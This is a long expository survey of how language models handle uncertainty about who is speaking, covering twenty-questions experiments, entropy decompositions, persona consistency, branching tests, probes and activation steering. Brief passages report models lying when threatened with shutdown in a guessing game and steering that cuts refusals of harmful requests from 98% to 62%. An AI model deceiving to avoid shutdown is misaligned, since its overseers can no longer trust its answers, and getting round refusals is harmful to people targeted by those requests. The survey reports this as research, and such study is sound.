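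Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, measured both effects with a game. They asked a version of GPT-4o to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, with 200 runs for each number. The model said yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs at temperature 1 and in 89.5% at temperature 0.1. It said yes to 3, 4 and 5 in about 4% to 6% of runs each, but never when top-p was 0.7.

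### The twenty-questions argument

A model asked to think of something may not have chosen anything. Shanahan and colleagues argue this using the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person chooses the object at the start, but they argue that a chatbot produces each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, so every answer rules out some of the remaining objects.

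They propose a test for any chat program that can regenerate its last reply. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names one that fits all its answers. The user then regenerates that reply. The predicted result is that the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start and kept to it. The test is a small version of the counting procedure, with the game so far as the passage and the objects as the candidates.

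Shanahan and colleagues infer by analogy that a chatbot never commits to one character either, though they leave open whether the model represents the possible characters internally. But a character's manner shows in almost every sentence, while a player can keep an object hidden for a whole game, so a long conversation may leave much less uncertainty about the character.

If every rerun names the same object, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might give that object a much higher probability than the others, and at temperature 0 it would repeat itself regardless. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why a random choice can't persist without being written down. The values stored between tokens are a fixed function of the model and the tokens so far, so chance affects later answers only through which tokens are sampled.

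Consistent answers are not evidence of an earlier choice either. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a number-guessing game whose host never settles on a number. For each guess, the host picks a random number that fits all the earlier answers, scores the guess against it and discards it. The resulting games have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host who chose a random number at the start. In simulations, both kinds of game lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

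### Whether models stay consistent

Models have done well in short games when the prompt gave them a lot of help. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the prompt listed 80 to 100 words with their attributes, and the game lasted at most 20 questions before a final guess. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradicting itself in 95.5% of games, and Flash-Lite, the cheapest version, in 82.5%.

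Models did much worse in longer games without such a list. Huang and colleagues had models choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradictions in 13.5% of 200 games and GPT-4o-mini in none. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a fixed hidden object, but when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have been mistakes in comparing objects.

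Kocakir and Ugurdag tested a current product, ChatGPT Voice, in November 2026. In their game, the host chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digits and says how many digits of each guess are correct and how many are in the right place. A program picked every guess at random from the numbers that fit all the earlier answers. In all five games, ChatGPT said it had chosen a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 fit its earlier answers, but it rejected that guess. When asked for its number at the end, in four games it named one that contradicted most of its answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten. Shanahan and colleagues expected the revealed object to fit the earlier answers, which requires tracking them more carefully than ChatGPT did here.

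A model can also change its choice without visible contradiction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten candidates and asked it to pick one secretly. After each turn, they asked it in a copy of the conversation which one it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and 23% when they were other things, such as animals. Yet a second model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's replies to the player. The temperature was 0, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes. The added dialogue probably changed which candidate was most likely.

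The wording of the question also matters. In the number game of Huang and colleagues, a model that had settled on one number would answer yes to one of the ten questions, so its rates of yes should add up to 1. For 11 of 17 models the total was below 0.05, because the models answered no to almost every question. Asking about each candidate separately therefore measures a tendency to answer no along with any preference among candidates. Asking for a name avoids this problem.

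### When the reasoning names an object

Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue or in code. The record then becomes part of the text the model continues.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a record in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. After four turns of hangman, they copied the game several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they took five words that fit the board, including the revealed one, and asked whether each was the secret word. Four open-weight models said yes only to the revealed word in 2% to 12% of games when given just the visible conversation, and in 82% to 98% when they also kept their hidden reasoning from earlier turns. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, the figure with the reasoning kept was between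 16% and 82%, so a record doesn't guarantee consistency.

A model can also contradict what it has written down. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote down its selected object on every turn. The experimenters then copied the game and asked about a different remaining object in each copy. Under neutral instructions, none of the three models denied every object. When threatened with shutdown for losing, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%.

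Two services can therefore give different results from the same visible conversation. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, while many other systems discard it after each turn. An experimenter who counts characters has to decide whether to start the runs before or after any reasoning. If the runs start after reasoning that concluded a parent wrote the note, nearly every continuation will probably have a parent as its speaker. If they start before the reasoning, its conclusion can differ between runs, and the shares include that variation.

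## Telling uncertainty about the speaker from random variation

Suppose a base model continues the note about the fever 100 times, and a classifier labels 74 of the continuations as a doctor's, 15 as a pharmacist's and 11 as a parent's. These shares could reflect the model's probabilities for the three speakers, or they could come from variation that has little to do with who is speaking.

### Four explanations for varied continuations

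The theory predicts a mixture over speakers. The note fits several people, and in each run the model continues it as one of them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe base models this way. Each continuation should keep one character throughout, and a clue about the speaker should make the continuations more alike. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) reports this pattern for grammar. It measures the model's uncertainty by the share of completions that fit each reading of an ambiguous sentence, and finds that a clarifying cue often shifts the completions towards the correct reading.

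All 100 continuations could also come from one doctor who is sometimes brisk and sometimes affectionate, with the classifier mistaking the affectionate ones for a parent's. If the doctor's manner changes from sentence to sentence, one long continuation should be as varied as many separate ones. But if each mood lasts for a whole text, we should expect the same results as from two different speakers, as with the yes-or-no questionnaire.

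Decoding at a temperature above 1 can also add variety, which disappears when the temperature returns to 1. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) estimates decoding randomness separately from ambiguity in the prompt and gaps in the model's knowledge. The paper notes that these estimates overlap, because an ambiguous prompt spreads probability over several interpretations, which makes decoding look more random. A prompt that doesn't make clear who is speaking would have the same effect.

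Finally, the model's own earlier words can influence the rest of the text. If chance puts "Love" into a continuation, later sentences have to fit it. Small differences can grow like this even without random sampling. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a simulated committee of AI agents that always chose the most probable token. The experimenters slightly disturbed a model's internal state at points where two tokens were nearly tied, and followed 15 cases in which this changed the text. The difference lasted in all of them, and the committee reached a different final decision in three. Sixteen replays without the disturbance matched the original exactly. The experimenters chose these cases, so the results don't show how common the effect is.

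| Explanation | One long continuation | New runs that start partway through it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture over speakers | Keeps one character | Increasingly keep that character |
| One speaker with changeable behaviour | Varies as much as separate runs do | Vary as much as runs from the start |
| Decoding noise | Contains unlikely words throughout | Contain new unlikely words |
| Influence of earlier words | Settles into a character as it goes | Increasingly keep that character |

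More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Splitting the variety into two parts

Let C be the speaker and Y some feature of the continuation, such as whether the sign-off is formal. The total variety of Y, measured by its entropy H(Y), has two parts:

H(Y) = I(C;Y) + H(Y|C)

H(Y|C) is the average variety left in Y once the speaker C is fixed. The mutual information, I(C;Y), is the part of the variety in Y that comes from differences between speakers. It is also how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about C, on average.

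In the invented cases below, a doctor and a parent are equally likely to be the speaker, and half of all sign-offs are formal. The entropies are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Doctor's formal rate | Parent's formal rate | Total H(Y) | Distinguishes speakers I(C;Y) | Remains H(Y\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
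| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A count of sign-offs would be the same in every row. In the second row, each speaker's sign-offs have an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit leaves 0.53 bits.

The balance also depends on the length of Y. Suppose a continuation contains 20 independent choices like the one in the second row. Together they identify the speaker almost perfectly, so I(C;Y) rises to nearly 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely speakers. The remaining variety grows to 20 × 0.47, or 9.4 bits. The speaker now accounts for only about a tenth of the total, even though 20 choices identify the speaker far better than one does, so the raw entropy of long continuations is a poor measure of uncertainty about the speaker.

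Part of the solution is to ignore differences in wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning before calculating entropy, because one idea can be worded in many ways. An experimenter studying speakers could similarly group continuations by the advice they give or the relationship they imply. Grouping them by apparent speaker would be circular, because the experimenter would have to decide who was speaking before measuring it, and would count an affectionate doctor as a parent.

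The experimenter also needs to know how each speaker behaves. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) solves a similar problem for ambiguous questions. It generates several clarifications of a question, samples the same number of answers to each, and pools all the answers. It then subtracts the average entropy within each clarification from the entropy of the pool, which gives an estimate of the uncertainty due to ambiguity. For the note about the fever, descriptions such as "A doctor wrote this note:" could serve as the clarifications. The experimenter would need to weight each candidate in the pool by its posterior, which has to come from another readout. If the weighted pool then differs from what the model writes without a description, the candidates, their weights or their descriptions are wrong. According to the paper, a clarification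 may not remove all the ambiguity. "A doctor" still leaves open which doctor, so the average entropy within each description includes some uncertainty about the speaker.

Small samples exaggerate the differences between speakers. Suppose 20 speakers all behave identically and sign off formally half the time, and an experimenter samples two notes from each. The two notes match half the time, so the average measured entropy within a speaker is 0.5 bits instead of 1. The entropy of all 40 notes pooled is about 0.98 bits. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives 0.48 bits of apparent difference between speakers, when there is none. The experimenter can avoid this bias by comparing how often two notes from the same speaker match with how often two notes from different speakers do. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves a related result for trained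 classifiers. For some measures of variety, calibration on pairs of answers is enough to separate lack of knowledge from true randomness.

### What the split can detect

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tested a split of this kind in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, where the hidden cause was what a user meant by a question. For example, "Who won the race?" could refer to many races. They measured how well each part of the variety separated 1,141 ambiguous questions from 830 unambiguous ones, using AUROC, the probability that a random ambiguous question ranks above a random unambiguous one. Guessing gives 0.5.

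| Measure | Gemma E2B | Gemma E4B | Mixed group of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variety | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| Part due to the user's intent | 0.658 | 0.668 | 0.602 |
| Part that remains | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.535 |

Total variety was almost useless for finding ambiguous questions. The part due to intent did better, but ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly. On 1,000 pairs of damaged and undamaged questions, the part due to intent scored between 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for total variety. If uncertainty about speakers behaves similarly, the amount of variety in a set of continuations is weak evidence of whether the speaker is unclear.

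Researchers disagree about what to call the two parts. They usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* classifies the variety within each clarification as epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that this variety would remain even for a perfect predictor. In the earlier example, a parent writes "Love" next with probability 0.30, and no amount of knowledge about the parent would make that word certain.

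Researchers also need to specify the hidden cause. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the usual formula treats the model's weights as the hidden cause. A company normally deploys one fixed set of weights, so the formula counts all the variety as aleatoric and gives an epistemic part of zero, however uncertain the model is about the speaker.

### Repeated samples from assigned personas

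The split is easier to measure when the experimenter chooses the persona, because the model can then write as the same persona several times. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, occupation and hobbies. Each model wrote three self-introductions per persona at temperature 0.9. Xiao and colleagues measured seven features of the language, including length, variety of vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. For each feature they calculated an intraclass correlation:

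ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within)

Here k is the number of texts per persona, which is 3. MS_within measures how much one persona's texts differ from each other, and MS_between measures how much the personas' averages differ. MS_between is scaled so that the two are equal if the persona makes no difference. The ICC estimates the share of the variance that comes from the persona. For example, if MS_between is 4 and MS_within is 1, the ICC is 3/6, or 0.5.

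The table gives the average ICC over the seven features, with the share of opening sentences that were unique among 500 introductions.

| Model | Average ICC | Unique openings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.41 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.34 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 72% |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.28 | 74% |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.23 | 94% |
| HER-32B | 0.22 | 93% |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.17 | 96% |

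The models with the most varied openings had the lowest ICCs. About 83% of the variance in MiniMax-M2-Her's language was between texts by the same persona, though the model, which its developer trained for role-play, looks the most diverse. Qwen3-4B's personas were the most consistent, partly because the model relied on a template. Almost 14% of its introductions began with the same sentence pattern.

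These figures are weaker evidence of whether the personas were recognisable. Someone can vary the length and hedging of their introductions and still be recognisable. The seven features leave out facts such as nationality, which appeared in 86% of the introductions on average. Xiao and colleagues also had no human self-introductions for comparison, so it isn't clear what ICC a real person's writing would have.

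An ICC also depends on how different the personas are. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in models' self-ratings and 89.5% in observers' ratings. About 7% came from differences between repeated conversations. But the personas differed in how intensely they expressed the characteristic being rated, so large differences between their ratings are unsurprising. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) avoids part of this problem by also reporting each kind of variance as a multiple of the variance in real people's answers. This shows whether a high ICC comes from distinct personas or just from very little noise.

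Attempts to make simulated people more diverse can instead make each person's answers less consistent. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that models exaggerate the correlations between people's opinions on unrelated issues. Raising the temperature, asking for less stereotyped answers and adding life stories all weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. With Qwen3.8-27B, the personas' answers became only 33% to 59% as consistent as those of real people asked again ten days later. When Bang and colleagues forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared. Giving each persona its own lasting departures from its party's views reduced the error in the correlations while keeping consistency at 95% of the human level.

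Assigned personas are an easier case than inferred ones. The description stays in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer the speaker from indirect evidence. The experimenter also sets how often each persona appears, whereas those shares are unknown for an ordinary text. And each new continuation of an ordinary text may have a different speaker, so the experimenter can't sample repeatedly from a known one.

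An assigned persona can leave the speaker partly undetermined. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits many people, so two runs can add incompatible details without any error by the model. Each run has described a different person who matches the list. In an ICC, that difference counts as noise within the persona, although it is uncertainty about the speaker. Kang and colleagues recommend adding each new detail to the prompt before the next run, or starting with a long life story that fits fewer people.

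### The branching test

The branching test provides repeated samples when the speaker is inferred. The experimenter samples many continuations, cuts each one after k tokens, and samples several new endings, called branches, from each cut with the same settings. A classifier then identifies the speaker of each branch and each original continuation, using only the text after the cut. If it also read the shared opening, branches from the same cut could look alike even when their endings differed.

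Suppose the speaker is a doctor in 70% of the original continuations and a parent in 30%. Two of these continuations have the same speaker with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. After a cut at 20 tokens, half of the openings lead to a doctor in 95% of their branches, and the other half do so in 45%. Two branches from the same opening then have the same speaker with an average probability of 0.71. If each continuation settles on a speaker, later cuts should bring this probability close to 1. If behaviour varies independently from sentence to sentence, every opening leads to a doctor 70% of the time, and the probability stays at 0.58 wherever the cut is.

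In this example, the doctor's average share across the branches is still 70%. It has to be, because of a basic rule of probability:

p(c|x) = Σ_u p(u|x) p(c|x,u)

Here u is a possible opening of k tokens, and c is the speaker the classifier identifies. The rule holds for any program that draws tokens one at a time according to the text so far, whether the variety comes from a mixture, a changeable speaker, a high temperature or the influence of earlier words. A match is therefore not evidence for a mixture. A mismatch larger than sampling error means that the procedure changed, for example because the temperature was different or hidden reasoning was removed. The equation becomes informative when the probabilities come from a different readout, which is the basis of the martingale test in a later section.

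The rule also helps interpret published results. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) resampled a model's answers to exam questions from the 25th and 200th tokens. Accuracy dropped in both cases, more sharply from the 200th token. The paper concludes that the model had already committed to a line of reasoning, which late resampling disrupted. But if the original and resampled answers used the same questions and settings, their average accuracy should be the same however committed the model was. Some other difference must explain the drop. For instance, the questions whose answers reach 200 tokens may tend to be harder.

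The most detailed branching experiment, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), tracked answers rather than speakers. The experimenters took one response from GPT-3.5, substituted other likely tokens at each position, sampled new endings, and recorded how often each final answer appeared. In one question about an actor, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, where Mia Sara suddenly replaced it. An answer's share can jump like this along one path even though its average over all possible next tokens stays the same.

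Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, branched on a character by having Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse from several openings. When the opening gave no gender, the nurse was usually a woman in a heterosexual relationship. An opening that made the nurse male led to more same-sex relationships, while one that made the nurse female changed little. Some stories that began with a "nurse and his partner" still made the nurse a woman, so a branch doesn't always keep the character its opening implies. Rios-Sialer chose these openings instead of sampling them, so averaging their results would recover the original shares only if each opening were weighted by its probability.

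If branches increasingly keep the same character, independent variation from moment to moment cannot be the whole explanation. The explanation could still involve a mixture over speakers, a lasting mood, or the influence of earlier words. The influence of earlier words can produce exactly the same behaviour as a mixture. Suppose an urn holds one "yes" ball and one "no" ball. To answer each question, someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same kind. There is no hidden speaker, and each answer makes the same answer more likely next time. The probability of three yeses in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. A speaker whose fixed yes-rate was chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 also says yes three times with probability 1/4. The two processes give the same probability to every sequence of answers, so no amount of branching can distinguish them.

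In other cases, earlier words may influence the text more than Bayes' rule allows. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be a doctor or a parent, and adding a comma raises the probability of a doctor to 95%. The odds have risen from 1 to 19, so a doctor should be 19 times as likely as a parent to put a comma there. An experimenter can check this by describing each speaker in the prompt and reading the comma's probability. If the two are about equally likely to use it, the comma is influencing the text for some reason other than what it reveals about the speaker. Bigelow and colleagues found that punctuation marks and other unexpected tokens could change GPT-3.5's final answer, but they didn't compare the size of the change with the evidence that the token provided.

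Testing whether earlier text changes unrelated behaviour can also help. If a model only imitates the surface of its earlier text, the effect should be limited to similar text, but if the earlier text changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, other behaviour should change too. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* put the same nonsensical, harmless questions in each prompt and varied only the yes-or-no style answers, which came from different personas. Models then behaved differently on safety-related questions, in line with the persona that had given the answers. This is hard to explain as imitation of wording, though it is still compatible with a single speaker in a lasting mood.

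### When the samples all agree

Identical continuations don't always mean that the speaker is clear. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate 210 everyday inferences from 0 to 100. For example, they rated how likely traffic is to be worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference, and each model answered 30 times. People's ratings varied more than Gemini 3's on every inference.

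In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number in all 30 runs. This agreement showed that the reply was stable, but a reply of 70 would still express considerable doubt about the traffic. Kamath and colleagues left Opus 4.6 out of their main comparison because it almost always answered without reasoning, which made the result difficult to interpret. For the other models, raising the temperature often produced endless random text before it produced human-like variation, and assigning different personas had little effect.

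Comparing runs with people also assumes that each run represents a new person. Thirty runs of an assistant may all have the same speaker, in which case a mixture over speakers would produce little variation. The samples would then show that the assistant is answering, but not how a wider range of speakers would answer.

The number game of Huang and colleagues gives a clearer example of misleading agreement. In every run, GPT-4.1 denied having picked any of the ten numbers. Its answers to each question look completely certain, but they can't all be true if it had picked one of the numbers.

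Post-training is one source of this uniformity, because it rewards a predictable voice. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations, and had each model write a person's next message. They measured how improbable the model's own messages and the real ones were under that model, per token. The two figures should be about equal if the model's distribution matches real messages, and they nearly were for the base models. The post-trained models gave very high probabilities to their own messages and much lower ones to what people had written. Their samples agreed with one another more than the evidence about the person justified.

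Equal figures don't prove that a distribution is right, since a model that gave every token the same probability would also produce them. But Kang and colleagues found that base models also preserved more of the variety in people's vocabulary, meaning and conversational behaviour than post-trained models did, so a base model is the better choice for estimating a distribution over speakers from samples. If a post-trained model never continues the note as a parent, a parent may be unlikely to have written it, or post-training may have made the model unlikely to write as a parent.

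A model's sampled answers can also agree when the model is internally uncertain. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agreed but were wrong. The model's activations were close to a direction associated with uncertainty, but counting the answers would have shown no uncertainty.

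## Reading the speaker from the model's activations

An experimenter with access to a model's activations can look in them for signs of the speaker before the model writes anything. This might reveal information that doesn't appear in the model's answers and samples. Most published work uses open-weight models, because commercial services don't normally return activations.

### How a linear probe works

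A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and passes an updated list to the next. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot from 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. Experimenters often use the list for the last token, because the model computes it from all the text so far.

A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To distinguish doctors from parents, the formula is

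q(doctor|h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. The experimenter collects activations for texts by known speakers and fits w and b so that q is high for doctors' texts and low for parents'. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. The experimenter then tests the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it.

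A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information either disappeared or took a form that a linear probe couldn't separate. A probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

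### What the probe's confidence measures

A probe estimates how often texts with similar activations had a given label in its training set, so its output depends on the mix of labels there. Suppose a pattern of activations is four times as likely for a doctor's note as for a parent's. A probe trained on equal numbers of each will give the doctor a probability of 0.8. If the training set has nine doctors' notes for every parent's, the odds become 36 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.97, although the model and the note are the same.

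Even with a realistic mix of speakers, a probe trained on true speakers learns to predict the true speaker, so its output can differ from the weight the model gives that speaker when continuing the text. The same is true of label probabilities calibrated on known authors.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell what a probe has recovered. It trained a probe to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would turn out to be correct. The probe and the model's stated probabilities were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC about 0.76), but the probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with the model's 0.093. The paper concludes that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when it writes a number. But training any classifier on real outcomes tends to calibrate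 it, whatever the model's own confidence was. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two other sources, which slightly supports the paper's conclusion, though a learned correction for overconfidence could also work on those questions.

Training a probe on the model's own answers avoids teaching it to predict the true speaker. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the target should be who the model takes its user to be, which may differ from who the user is. They asked models multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of a user, read the probabilities of the answer letters, and averaged them over several orderings of the options. Training on such labels brings a probe closer to the model's own distribution, but any faults in the label probabilities carry over to the probe.

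### Age, gender, education and status

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read the user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with a user for whom one of these attributes was specified. After each conversation, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained the probes on the activations at its last token.

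The probes were between 94% and 98% accurate on conversations left out of training. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the wording. They displayed the results on a dashboard as the chatbot's confidence about its user. But they had trained a separate probe to distinguish each category from the others, so the percentages didn't have to add up to 100. As they note, the system could represent a user as both strongly male and strongly female.

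In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg tested how much of this accuracy the wording could explain by training a classifier on the same collection of conversations. The classifier used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, with no access to a language model.

| Attribute | Categories | Probe on activations | Wording only | Most common category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
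| Age | 4 | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 96% | 33% |

All four probe accuracies fall within the 95% confidence interval for the wording classifier. When Garg trained that classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of what it had learned was how GPT-3.5 writes rather than anything about the user.

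Garg's result undermines the step from high accuracy to the claim that Llama-2-Chat has an internal model of its user. It doesn't show that the chatbot lacks one. The conversations were supposed to reflect each attribute, so their wording gave the answer away and left the probes little room to show anything more. Garg measures that room with the formula

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

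The floor is the wording classifier's accuracy, and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy, taken here as 100%. For gender, the probe scores about 2 percentage points above the floor, out of a possible 8, which is too small a gain to interpret. The rise in accuracy across layers is also inconclusive, because later layers could make cues in the wording easier for a linear probe to use.

Probes can be much more accurate than wording classifiers when the test texts differ from the training texts. In another of Garg's comparisons, probes trained to recognise true statements about the sizes of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A wording classifier with the same training was 49% accurate, no better than guessing. An equivalent test for speakers would be to train a probe on one kind of clue about the speaker and test it on another.

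### Indirect clues about the speaker

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran a similar test on three open-weight models. They trained probes only on opening messages, in which users either stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no personal details, which was labelled "no information". They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated these details but asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or personality, some of them chosen to match a stereotype.

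When the questions covered stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified up to 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. A wording classifier trained on the opening messages would have no basis for connecting miso soup with being Asian, so the connection probably came from the model. However, the models' replies stayed in the conversation, and some may have used words such as "Asian" that also appeared in the probes' training data.

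The same models almost never revealed these assumptions when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. In this case, the probe detected an assumption that influenced the model's writing but that direct questions did not reveal.

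Stereotypes could also outweigh what users had said about themselves. The probe for Llama gave the wrong gender for up to 38.6% of users who had stated their gender and then asked about topics associated with another gender.

The "no information" category was less reliable. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Gemma and Llama increasingly classified users as children, perhaps because the probes had been trained on single messages rather than long conversations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in stories and recommendations. A high score for "no information" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model spreads its probability across the groups.

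Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit statements can fail on real conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, such probes scored 0.99 on new explicit statements but 0.43 on real conversations in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare and common categories equally. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The labels differed as well as the texts, because the correct answer for a real conversation was the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Part of the drop could therefore come from a difference between what the user's words imply and what the model answers.

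### Changing activations to test their effect

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour, experimenters add it to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + m × d

Here d is the direction and m is the strength of the push. Pushing the activations along d is called steering. If d represents the user's education, increasing m should make the model respond as if to someone more educated, with no change to the prompt.

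Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat's replies to 30 questions per attribute, pushing its activations in opposite directions to get two replies to each question. GPT-4 then matched the replies to the directions correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot originally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights. Wording in the training conversations can't explain such effects, because the experimenters changed only the activations.

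The best steering results came from probes trained at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence about the user. Probes trained on that sentence identified attributes slightly more accurately, but steering with them succeeded for only 80% to 93% of questions.

Holmov and colleagues found that steering can also affect safety. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. Pushing its activations from "adversarial" towards "benign" user intent lowered the refusal rate to 62% for the same requests. Changing the user's apparent gender had about as little effect as pushing in a random direction.

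Steering may change several attributes at once. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama towards a particular value of one attribute, 78% of its answers about that attribute changed, but so did 37% of its answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of these other changes could be reasonable inferences, since income and education, for example, are related in real people. The changes also mean that a direction's label may describe only part of its effect.

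### Steering as a change in the prior

These experiments show that a direction influences behaviour, but they don't show what distance along it corresponds to a probability of, say, 0.7. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes a formula that relates distance to probability.

Bigelow and colleagues used five datasets, each about one persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model has to say whether it would make each one. The persona would say yes to half of them and no to the other half. Before the test question, the prompt contained between 0 and 128 similar questions, all answered as the persona would. The researchers measured the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct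 assigned to "Yes" and "No".

To steer the model, they took the average activations for answers that matched the persona and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then added this difference to the model's activations at one layer, at many strengths.

They start from the odds form of Bayes' rule, with the persona as one candidate and its complement, which covers everything else, as the other. In logarithms, the persona's odds are a sum of prior and evidence. Bigelow and colleagues replace each part with a simple expression:

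log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial log-odds, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a, γ and α determine how much steering and the examples affect the log-odds. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior, while the examples act as evidence.

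The table uses invented constants (b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5) and a push that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
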